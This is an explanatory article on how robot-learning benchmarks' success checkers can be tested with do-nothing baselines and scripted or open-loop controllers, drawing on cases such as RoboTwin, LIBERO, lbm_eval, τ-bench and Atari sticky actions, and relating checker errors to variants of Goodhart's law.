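# Testing robot success metrics with a do-nothing baseline and a scripted arm

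## What does a robot's success check measure, and what is Goodhart's law?

A learned robot policy is a program that turns camera images, joint readings and usually a written instruction into robot actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that do this for a wide range of tasks. Researchers compare policies mostly by success rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) called it the dominant metric in the literature and complained that papers commonly report it with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success.

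In simulation, the success criterion is a few lines of code, and two simple tests help show what passing it means. The no-op baseline is the score of a robot commanded to hold still for the whole attempt. The scripted-arm test runs a fixed motion program, with no learned components, through the same evaluation. Papers use various names for both tests. If a motionless robot or a script that receives no camera images scores well, the success rate does not measure the skill readers assume it does.

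### One rollout and its checker

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In one of its tasks, "place object stand", the robot is told to put an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The simulator places the mouse and the stand on a table. The policy then works in closed loop. It receives the current camera images and joint readings, outputs a short stretch of motion, receives new images that show the result, and repeats this until the attempt ends. One attempt from one starting scene is called a rollout, or episode.

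During a rollout, the benchmark repeatedly runs a success checker, a hand-written rule that takes the simulator's state and returns true or false. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so the rule can compare coordinates directly without a camera. On a physical robot, someone would have to estimate those positions from images. For this reason, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to score robot behaviour, treats this kind of check as a tool for simulation only.

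Going by the description that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, the checker for this task amounts to:

```
offset  = horizontal distance between object and stand
success = offset is within 3 cm
          and last command to left gripper  was "open"
          and last command to right gripper was "open"
```

The rule counts the gripper as open when the commanded value is above 0.8. It doesn't check whether the fingers, which take time to move, have opened. It also doesn't check the mouse's height or whether the mouse is touching the stand. Song and colleagues wrote a short test program to reach a state where these omissions matter. The program grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and sent the open command. The checker returned false before the command and true on the next physics step, while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm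 above the stand. The episode ended there as a success.

It ended there because of a convention, the first-success rule: a rollout counts as a success, and often stops, at the first step on which the checker returns true. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, another widely used benchmark, follow the same convention. They write the goal of a task as a function g that maps each simulator state to 0 or 1. They build g from conditions such as On(A, B), In(A, B) or Open(X), and the simulation stops once all the conditions for the task hold. For N rollouts, where s is the state of the simulator at step t:

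```
success rate = (1/N) × sum over rollouts of [ max over t of g(s_t) ]
```

Taking the maximum means that a rollout needs only one accepted step, and nothing that would have happened afterwards affects its score. Liu and colleagues formally define the robot's objective as maximising the sum of g over all steps, which would favour a robot that gets the object into place and leaves it there. When the episode stops at the first accepted step, however, that sum cannot exceed one, so a lasting result earns nothing extra.

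To see what the rule cuts off, Song and colleagues took ten RoboTwin test runs that had ended in success with the object still in the gripper, and let them continue with the gripper commanded to open. The object finished in the correct place in all ten. The rule therefore credits a policy that was about to let go slightly early, but it gives the same credit to a policy that would have stopped there without finishing the task, and the two recorded episodes are identical.

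### Two directions of error, and two kinds of control

Song and colleagues call a rollout a phantom success when the checker accepts it although the robot did not carry out the instruction, as with the mouse in mid-air. A silent failure is a rollout that the checker rejects although the robot did carry out the instruction. In their example, the robot is told to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. It does so, but the checker returns false because the code also requires the bottles to be at the centre of the table, which is not part of the instruction. In both cases, a person judges whether the robot carried out the instruction by reading it and looking at the scene at the moment of the checker's verdict.

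These are the false positives and false negatives of any diagnostic test, and they push the success rate in opposite directions:

```
reported rate = true rate + (phantom successes − silent failures) / N
```

A hundred rollouts with six false successes and six false failures would therefore give the correct success rate despite twelve wrong verdicts. Comparing that rate with a human count would not reveal the errors, so someone has to compare the verdicts for each rollout. Few people seem to do this. Wan and colleagues observe that benchmarks report the check's error rate far less often than the success rate based on it.

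A robot's success check can be tested with controls, as laboratories test an assay. A negative control is a run that should fail, and the obvious choice is a robot that doesn't move. A positive control is a run that should pass. This is usually a scripted expert, a motion program that receives the true object positions and is meant to complete the task. RoboTwin 2.0 includes a positive control by keeping an evaluation seed, the number that fixes a starting scene, only if the scripted expert passes the checker on that seed.

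This is useful because it screens out scenes in which even the intended solution fails. But a checker that always returned true would also pass. The expert sets the mouse down on the stand, so its runs don't show how the checker treats a mouse held high above the stand. A motionless robot, used as a negative control, would also have missed this defect because it never lifts the mouse, so finding the defect took a run designed to test for it.

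### The benchmarks

A few benchmarks account for most of the evidence. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 preprints with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

- LIBERO has 130 tasks with written instructions, in four suites that vary the layout, the objects, the goal, or all of these together.
- CALVIN gives the robot chains of five instructed tasks and reports the average number completed.
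- SimplerEnv reproduces physical robot set-ups in simulation, mainly for policies that learned from real-world data.
- RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two arms, with heavy random variation in background, lighting, table height and clutter.
- *RoboCasa* (2024) offers 100 household tasks and 120 simulated kitchens.
- *RoboCasa365* (2026) enlarges that to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, combine 42 simulated tasks, grouped under five abilities such as memory and precision, with 18 tasks on physical robots. They report a score for partial progress next to the success rate.

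### A right verdict that shows too little

In the case of the mouse in mid-air, the checker's verdict is wrong about what happened, and anyone who watched the recording would object. A pass can also mislead in a way that no recording reveals. The robot does what the instruction asked and the checker correctly returns true, but the pass doesn't show the ability that people credit the robot with. Jiang and colleagues compare this to passing a written driving test by memorising the answer key, where the pass is genuine but is no evidence that the person can drive.

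Jiang and colleagues call a policy a shortcut if it reaches a score without having the ability being tested. Under their strict standard, a score is evidence of an ability only if every policy with a comparable score has that ability. Suppose a benchmark draws its instructions from a short public list. A policy can then ignore the instructions and use the task number to decide what to do. If it puts the right bowl on the plate, that success doesn't show whether it would understand a reworded request. They do not claim that high scorers lack the ability, since a capable policy would also score high.

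Better checker code fixes a wrong verdict, but to remove a shortcut, the benchmark's designers have to change the scenes, the instructions or the rules about training data. A no-op baseline or a scripted arm can reveal either fault, but someone then has to look at the rollouts to find out which it was.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly, to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal, G, and its proxy, M, to collapse. In the paper's model,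 a decision-maker does not fully know G, so they use M instead and keep only the options whose M reaches some threshold. In robot testing, the options are candidate policies, G is how reliably a policy does the work people want from it, and M is its success rate under the checker. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the effect.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If M equals G plus a random error, the candidate with the highest M probably has both a good G and a lucky error, so its G will tend to be lower than its M. Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, by its test score has this effect. LIBERO has no separate validation set, and Liu and colleagues themselves kept the best of their saved checkpoints. When Jiang and colleagues did the same with a small model, it averaged 97.6% over the four suites they tested, compared with 95.1%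 for the final checkpoint. Luck probably does not explain the whole gap, because with 500 rollouts per suite and a true success rate of 95%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Some checkpoints may really have been better than others, but the best score alone does not show how much of the gap was luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes this as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for noise of a known size.

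Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when selection pushes the candidates into a range where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. A result from SimplerEnv may be an example. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on a block-stacking task with the blocks starting on top of support blocks instead of directly on the table, an arrangement that also appears in the training data. The two weaker policies changed little, with CogACT-Base going from 20.8% to 22.2%. The two stronger ones dropped sharply, with X-VLA falling from 59.7% to 31.3%. Jiang and colleagues suspect the cause is the benchmark's single fixed camera, which makes height hard to estimate and may lead policies to act as if every block sits on the table. If they are right, the top scores were high partly because those policies were better fitted to blocks sitting directly on the table. X-VLA still scored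 higher than CogACT-Base after the change, but its lead shrank from 39 percentage points to 9.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Another RoboTwin task has the robot place a cup on a coaster. Song and colleagues describe a state in which the cup is on the coaster and the arm has moved away, but the checker returns false because the last gripper command was 0.7 and the code requires more than 0.8. An engineer who rescaled the policy's gripper output could raise the success rate without getting any more cups onto coasters. The new rate might even be more accurate, but it would be a mistake to interpret the increase as better cup placement.

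Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. On a leaderboard, that party is a competing team, which gains from a high rank whether or not its policy is useful. RoboDojo ranks policies on public layouts and reruns submitted models on hidden ones, to discourage teams from tuning by hand to the layouts they can inspect.

A defective checker alone does not cause any of the four kinds of Goodhart failure; someone must also use its score to choose something. Until then, a defect such as the rule that accepts a mouse in mid-air is an ordinary measuring error. Selection can happen in training, when developers use the checker's verdict as the reward, or when they choose a checkpoint or decide what to publish. Jiang and colleagues note that authors pick the benchmarks they report and tune their methods to lead on them, so new papers almost always claim the best result on every benchmark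 they include.

The optimisation pressure differs greatly between these cases. Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a score to choose among candidates produced without access to it and having a search optimise against it. They argue that errors average out in the first case, but that in the second, one rare region where the score is wrong can be enough to make it unusable. The first claim seems too optimistic about hand-written checkers. Random errors average out, but a checker with no height test favours the same kind of policy every time, even when it is used only to pick the best of five candidates.

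Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a checker passes a motionless robot, because nobody trained the robot or selected it for its score. The fault was in the task or the code from the start.

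## How can a robot that does nothing be scored as a success?

A success checker tests the state of the scene, usually with no record of how the scene got that way. If the scene starts in an accepted state, or drifts into one, a robot that never moves will pass. The no-op baseline measures how often this happens, with the same scenes, checker and time limit as for the policies under comparison. In the notation used earlier, where g is the checker:

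```
no-op baseline = (1/N) × sum over scenes of
                 [ max over t of g(state at step t, robot holding still) ]
```

If every task requires the robot to move something, this number should be zero.

### What counts as holding still

Sending a robot all zeros keeps it still when an action is a change in position, but may not otherwise. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues hold an arm still in the LIBERO simulator by commanding zero change to the hand's pose with the gripper open. The arm drifts by a few millimetres at most over 300 steps.

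Other set-ups use absolute targets. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), Kshirsagar and Rypkema trained policies that output a position and orientation for each of two robot hands, plus two gripper widths. In that format, a zero position is a point in space, and the arm would move towards it. A true no-op has to repeat the robot's starting pose and gripper widths.

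Rescaling causes a similar problem. Many policies output numbers between −1 and 1, which other code then stretches to the range of motion in the training data. If that range runs from −1 cm to +3 cm per step, an output of zero moves the hand 1 cm on every step. The tester also has to choose a gripper command. The RoboTwin rule described earlier accepts an object on a stand only if the last command to each gripper was "open", so that choice could decide whether the same motionless arm passes or fails. Measuring how far the arm moved is a useful check for any action format.

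The run also has to last the full time limit, because objects can settle, roll or fall on their own. Jang and colleagues let the objects settle for ten no-op steps and then confirmed that none of the goals in their scenes was already met. This rules out tasks that are complete at the start, but an object could still topple into place later in a 300-step episode.

Some scenes are much less stable. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of bugs in seven robot benchmarks, describes a fault in LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered scenes. The loader puts objects into a kitchen at the positions they had in a living room, so they fall from mid-air and bounce off the table. The fall makes that task impossible, but under the first-success rule, an episode would count as a success if an object merely passed through an accepted position while falling.

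### Five boxes above the goal

Kshirsagar and Rypkema found that lbm_eval, a simulated benchmark from the Toyota Research Institute, scores some scenes as successes even if the robot does nothing. In their task, a robot arm has 15 seconds to pick up a randomly placed box and put it inside a circle in the middle of the table. They ran each policy on 200 scenes. The same five scenes passed in every evaluation, about 0.3 seconds after the start, while every failed run lasted the full 15 seconds. In these five scenes, the box starts directly above the goal circle. A recording of one of them shows both arms stationary when the pass registers.

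They inferred the fault from the timing and from the fact that the same five scenes passed for independently trained policies of different designs, which pointed to the starting scenes as the cause. They did not run a motionless robot as a separate test. They then excluded every pass that took less than one second, watched the recording of each remaining pass, and reported results on the other 195 scenes. They note that without the one-second rule, a policy that does nothing would have scored 2.5%.

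A short formula removes the free passes from a published score. Let s be the share of scenes that pass without any action, and p the success rate on the rest. If every policy also passes the free scenes, then:

```
observed = s + (1 − s) × p

p = (observed − s) / (1 − s)
```

Here s is 5/200, or 0.025. For a policy with an observed rate of 7.5%, the formula gives (0.075 − 0.025) / 0.975, or 5.1%. Kshirsagar and Rypkema give both rates for all nine of their evaluations, so the formula can be checked against their counts:

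| Evaluation | Observed, 200 scenes | Formula | Reported, 195 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step policy, original run | 7.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Single-step policy, second run | 14.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Single-step policy, third run | 5.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Each of the six others | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The figures agree because the assumption behind the formula holds here: no policy lost any of the five free passes.

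Even a correction of 2.5 percentage points matters at the bottom of this table. Without it, the six weakest results look half as good as the third run of the single-step policy, although they contain no successes. Most of those six evaluations used policies trained to predict several actions at once. The paper's main finding, that this design failed completely with about 100 demonstrations, would have been hard to see in the uncorrected scores.

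When the assumption holds, free passes don't change the ranking of the policies, but they multiply the gap between any two of them by 1 − s, where s is the share of scenes that are free. With five free scenes in 200, the effect is negligible, but if 40% of the scenes were free, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 6.

These scenes do not seem to have distorted any score in the benchmark's original paper, which gives no success rate for this task. However, the benchmark's instructions recommend the task as a starting point for new users.

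### A task with the same start and destination

The lbm_eval boxes started above the goal because of random placement. In RoboCasa, the household benchmark, Chen and colleagues traced successes that required no action to the code that builds the scene. The ArrangeDrinkware task involves moving objects from one counter to another, but the code can pick the same counter as both source and destination, so that the task is complete before the robot moves.

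Chen and colleagues repaired the task by drawing a new scene whenever the starting scene already passed the success check. The success rate of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, then fell from 20% to 0%. If π0.5 had originally passed every scene that began complete and no others, about one scene in five began that way. This estimate is rough because the repaired test used different scenes and both rates carry sampling error.

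Successes that a robot can get by doing nothing mislead most at low scores, such as 20% on a kitchen task, because they can account for most or all of the total. Most readers would have taken that 20% as a sign of weak but real ability. These successes would hardly matter on a task where a policy scores 95%.

Chen and colleagues advise checking that the scene does not already count as a success before the robot acts. This takes one call to the checker per scene and would catch the ArrangeDrinkware fault. It could miss the lbm_eval boxes, whose passes register about 0.3 seconds into the run, so a full-length run with a motionless robot is still needed.

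### An empty reply that beat GPT-4o

The clearest parallel outside robotics is τ-bench, a benchmark for software agents. A language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to look up and change database records. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse.

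The scorer counts such a task as a success if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35% of the same tasks.

The correction formula fails on these numbers because it gives a negative success rate, (0.35 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about −5%. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that an empty reply passes, perhaps by making changes it should have refused to make. The formula doesn't apply when an active agent can fail such tasks, so someone has to remove them and recount the rest one by one.

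Removing these tasks would weaken τ-bench, which is partly meant to test whether agents recognise impossible requests. A better fix would be to keep the tasks and have the scorer distinguish a refusal from silence.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the retail tasks. In a test, the official scorer accepted an empty run on 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%), because the correct outcome for those tasks leaves the database unchanged and requires no answer.

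Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which they ask developers to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Some developers now do so. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools to carry out delegated tasks, reports that an agent that sends one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passes 0 of 397 tasks.

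### Graded scores

Graded scores can also reward inaction, and the fault is harder to spot because there is no individual false pass to look at. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case involving an agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One measure compared the outputs of the old and new code and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 test units, so an empty conversion outscored the real agent on every headline measure published up to that point.

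The paper proposes rejecting any headline measure on which a do-nothing agent scores as well as a reference agent. This is a weak test, because the τ-bench airline score would pass it if the reference agent completed 40% of the tasks, even though an empty reply passes 38%.

For walking robots, the size of the effect follows from a standard reward formula. Developers often train a robot to follow speed commands with a reward of this form:

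```
reward = exp( −(commanded speed − actual speed)² / 0.25 )
```

Perfect tracking gives a reward of 1. If the command is 0.5 m/s and the robot stands still, the squared error is 0.25, so the reward is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The reward for standing still rises to 0.78 when the command is 0.25 m/s and falls to 0.02 when it is 1 m/s.

Current codebases use this formula. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* documentation page gives it with a default divisor of 0.25. The tracking function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* divides the squared error by the square of a setting called `std`, so setting `std` to 0.5 produces the same curve.

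A second term usually rewards the robot for turning at the commanded rate. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, calls a sum of such terms for forward speed, sideways speed and turning a "standard velocity-tracking reward". A robot told to walk straight ahead earns the full turning reward by standing still. If speed and turning carry equal weight, and the divisor for speed is 0.25, a motionless robot told to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s earns (0.37 + 1) / 2, or 68% of the maximum tracking reward.

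This is mainly a problem for training, where a policy may settle for the reward it gets without walking. *SHOES* (2026) adapts the walking policies of legged robots to changed hardware. It reports that keeping the extra reward terms from the first stage of training in the second stage made the policy collapse into standing still or walking conservatively. Those terms include penalties on unwanted body motion, which a stationary robot largely avoids.

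Developers can also design the reward so that inaction earns as little as possible. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb onto high platforms. The task reward was 0 on any time step when the robot beat its best progress so far and −1 on every other time step, so a robot that held still would get the lowest possible task reward throughout.

A do-nothing score is also useful when it is close to zero, because a policy can score below it. For example, *100-seed sim eval results* (2026), an individual's project log, compares four learned policies with a zero-action control on a simulated SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The arm has to pick up a toy boat and bring it to a disk on the table. The four policies and the control each ran on the same 100 starting scenes, with 30 seconds per run. None of the 500 runs succeeded, so all four policies had the same success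 rate as an arm that did nothing.

The author had also chosen in advance a graded measure of how much closer the boat was to the disk at the end than at the start. The zero-action control scored 0.00 cm. One policy, teacher80k, averaged −0.73 cm, with a 95% confidence interval for its difference from the control of −1.18 to −0.34 cm. It moved the boat by at least half a centimetre in 56 scenes, 38 times away from the disk and 18 times towards it. The other three policies were not distinguishable from doing nothing on this measure.

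Teacher80k scores highest of all on another measure in the same log, which uses the closest the boat came to the disk at any point in the run. Its average gain was 0.58 cm. Like the first-success rule, this measure ignores everything after the best moment. Because the starting position counts, no policy can score below the motionless control, so the measure cannot show that a policy made things worse. The log's author warns that the simulator is not yet a reliable gauge of policy quality, and the result is little evidence of how teacher80k would do on a physical arm.

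### Policies that never start

Trained policies sometimes behave exactly like the do-nothing baseline. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested four kinds of policy on a physical SO-101 arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. In the most common failure across 930 attempts of up to 30 seconds each, the arm never left its rest pose.

This happened in 96% of attempts with one version of Diffusion Policy, a common method for learning from demonstrations. That version's training demonstrations included the idle moments before the human operator began to move. The rate was 47% for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and zero for π0.5 and for ACT, another widely used method.

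Cowling tested how well each policy predicted the operator's actions in recordings kept out of training. When trained on 200 demonstrations, the same Diffusion Policy version had the lowest prediction error in the study, but it succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts on the robot. The errors are not fully comparable across methods, because Cowling measured them over different lengths of time. Even if they were, a test made up of demonstrations couldn't reveal this failure, since the operator always moved eventually.

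Cowling compares the failure to a known problem in self-driving, where a policy learns from its data that a stopped car usually stays stopped. In four matched pairs of training set-ups, removing the idle opening from the demonstrations raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Across all attempts with the trimmed data, the arm failed to start only 9% of the time.

Cowling's success rate of 3 in 110, or 2.7%, is close to the 2.5% that a motionless robot would score on the lbm_eval task. Those three successes were real, because the ball never started in the basket. But on a benchmark where some trials pass without any action, a policy that almost never moves would pass nearly all of those trials, and without a do-nothing baseline its score would look like a small amount of skill.

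Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from the success rate among attempts in which the arm moved. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all attempts and π0.5 in 73%, but among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Almost all of the difference came from SmolVLA's failures to start. A developer who saw only the overall rates might have tried to improve SmolVLA's grasping, which was already nearly as good as π0.5's.

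### When holding still is correct

Some tests give a robot no task it can carry out, so the right response is to stay still. Jang and colleagues ran such tests on VLAs using LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove, set in the same kitchen. They kept the starting scenes the same and replaced the instruction with an empty string, a vague request ("do something"), a nonsense string ("xxx") or a request that the robot could not fulfil. They counted a robot as not having started only if its hand moved less than 5 cm, it touched nothing and it completed no task.

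Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction, and every policy started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of the six completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of them. Jang and colleagues then trained one policy on examples in which the right response to a missing or meaningless instruction was to hold still. The policy no longer completed tasks in those cases, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the policy still started moving when the request was impossible.

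They attribute the behaviour partly to training data in which every instruction comes with a demonstration of the task. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot is stationary, so the policy has no examples of waiting to learn from. But Cowling found that deleting idle steps got the arm moving. A policy probably needs examples of both moving and waiting, with instructions that make clear which one applies.

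A no-op baseline would score 100% on the empty-instruction test, and that score would be correct because a robot with no instruction should do nothing. In the τ-bench case, by contrast, the airline agent was supposed to look up the rules and turn the customer down, and an empty reply does neither.

But even a correct pass can be weak evidence. Cowling's Diffusion Policy would probably do very well on a test of holding still because it rarely moves. Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by also running each policy on the original instructions from the same starting scenes. The six policies completed between 75.5% and 96.0% of those tasks. A motionless robot would get full marks on the empty instructions and should get none on the original ones. Averaging the two results would give it 50%, so they need to stay separate.

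## What does it show when a fixed arm script passes?

A script that moves the arm can pass far more often than a motionless robot, which can pass only where a scene needs no action. The script's passes are also harder to interpret, because the object may really end up where it should. If a script without a camera puts a can of soup in a basket, the pass is genuine, but it shows that the scene did not require the robot to see the can, understand the instruction or correct its movement.

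What a result means depends on how much information the script receives:

| Script | Information it receives | What a real pass shows | What could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind replay | None during the run; it repeats a recorded motion | The scene needed no perception, language or feedback | Objects in different places, or small contact differences that grew |
| Lookup script | The task's number | One stored position per object was close enough | Objects too far from the stored positions, or a poor motion program |
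| Script with true positions | Object positions, once at the start | The scene is solvable without watching the objects move | A task that needs feedback, or a poor motion program |
| Scripted expert | True positions, sometimes throughout the run | The scene is solvable and the checker accepts one proper solution | A fault in the scene, the simulator, the checker or the expert |

A failure is usually weaker evidence than a pass, because a clumsy script can fail on any task. To test whether missing information caused a failure, testers can run the same motion program twice, once with stored positions and once with the true ones. If only the second run succeeds, the first failed because it lacked the true positions.

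### Replaying a recorded motion

*DexArena* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, shows how often recorded motions succeed without feedback. Its developers recorded people controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset, then replayed each recording's joint commands from its original starting scene, with no corrections. Of 4,112 recordings, 3,222 (78%) reached the goal again. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing tasks and 65% for insertion.

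The replays were imperfect because the simulator cannot restore its internal record of which surfaces are pressing on each other. Each replay therefore starts with slightly different contacts. The difference can grow while the hand is touching things, and a human operator would have corrected for it.

Each recording ran only in the scene it came from, so these rates aren't evidence of a shortcut in the benchmark. A test for a shortcut would need to run a single recording per task in all the scenes used to score policies. The developers instead used the replays as a filter and released only recordings that worked a second time. That guarantees usable demonstrations, but it probably also favours motions that need little correction.

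It can be hard to give a replay the same scene twice. Chen and colleagues found that in RoboTwin, the same seed can put clutter in different places depending on how many episodes have already run. In RoboCasa, two runs that start with the same seed can build different scenes for the same trial number. A replay that fails under these conditions may have failed only because the scene was different.

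Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, got exact replays by rebuilding each scene from its seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first physics step onward, along with any values that the benchmark's code had written between steps. Restoring a saved state partway through did not reproduce the motion exactly in PhysX, the physics engine behind RoboTwin. Once objects were touching, the motion drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres.

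### Memorised Atari games

Researchers met the same problem earlier in video games. The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play Atari 2600 games, and its original version was fully deterministic. Every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, with the points each one earned. It follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because nothing in the game varies, a single try is enough to determine a sequence's exact score.

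The remedy was "sticky actions". At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game, while a program that responds to the screen can adjust. The paper compares average scores with and without sticky actions, for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen:

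| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original version, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored lower than DQN on all five games, and DQN's scores hardly changed.

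The paper also concludes that random starting states are not enough, because the game is still deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute continue to do well. This matters for robot benchmarks that vary only the starting scene, such as LIBERO, which has 50 fixed starting states per task. In principle, a program that recognised the starting state could play back a stored motion for it, although small physical differences might make some runs fail.

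Later work adopted sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turned them on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, a later algorithm, still scored higher than DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the 25% setting in all its experiments.

### Walking without sensing

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried something similar with simulated walking robots. They made each joint swing back and forth according to a sine wave:

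```
target angle of joint i = a_i × sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i
```

Here a sets the size of the swing, b its centre and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, roughly matching a leg's swing and its push against the ground. An automatic search adjusted about a dozen of these numbers to raise the total reward. After that, the motion was fixed and did not depend on what the robot's body was doing.

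Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with learned policies on five standard tasks, including two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. These are the average total rewards:

| Task | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

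The paper lists the same mean and standard error for PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, so one of those entries may be a copying error. Even so, the oscillators score in PPO's range, and they beat SAC on Swimmer. A score of 1,500 on Walker2d is therefore no evidence that a policy uses its sensors to keep its balance.

These oscillators can't match SAC's much higher scores on the other four tasks, but their own scores depend on the search budget. Tripling it raised them to 2,130 on Ant and 4,003 on HalfCheetah. A weak result from a quick search would have made the tasks look harder than they are.

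The oscillators' main weakness appeared when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots at random with a force of 5 newtons. Sensor noise and failures didn't affect the oscillators, but they quickly lowered SAC's scores. On a physical four-legged robot, the oscillators walked at 0.36 m/s, down from 0.55 m/s in simulation. SAC fell from 0.81 m/s to 0.04 m/s because its commands were too jerky for the hardware. Raffin and colleagues had deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for a real robot, so this result is weak evidence of how a carefully trained policy would do. They don't propose replacing learning with oscillators, because a robot has to sense a fall to recover from it.

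The term "open-loop" also needs qualifying, because a low-level controller still reads the joint angles to work out how much torque to apply. Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the environment. Scripted arms usually have a similar controller, so their motors respond to the arm's own position even when the script takes no input from the scene.

### The placement radius

A lookup script works only if each object always starts close to its stored position. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, proposed a way to measure this from a benchmark's files, without running a policy or even the simulator. The placement radius, R, is the radius of the smallest disc that contains all of an object's shipped positions, meaning its positions in the starting states that come with the benchmark:

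```
R = min over points c of [ max over shipped states s of
    distance between c and the object's position in s ]
```

A single point lies within a distance δ of every shipped position exactly when R is at most δ. The distance between the two positions furthest apart would be a poor substitute for R. For example, if there are only two positions and they are 2 cm apart, a script that stores their midpoint is never off by more than 1 cm.

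Allada and colleagues applied this to the four LIBERO suites. Each task file declares a rectangle in which the target object may start, so they could also compare the declared region with the positions in the shipped states:

| Suite | Declared side | Shipped spread | R of the target, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5.0 cm | 0.0–1.9 cm | 0.30 cm (0.00–1.17) |
| Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm | 2.15 cm (1.49–4.49) |
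| Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.48 cm (0.00–2.48) |
| Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 3.10 cm (2.85–3.28) |

In each of LIBERO-Object's ten tasks, the robot must put a different grocery item in a basket. The files specify a 5 × 5 cm starting region for the item, but in six tasks it starts at the same point in all 50 states, to within numerical precision. The ten items share two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks using each, so a script would need only two stored points to reach all ten. The basket's starting position varies a little more, with a radius of 1.67 to 1.98 cm.

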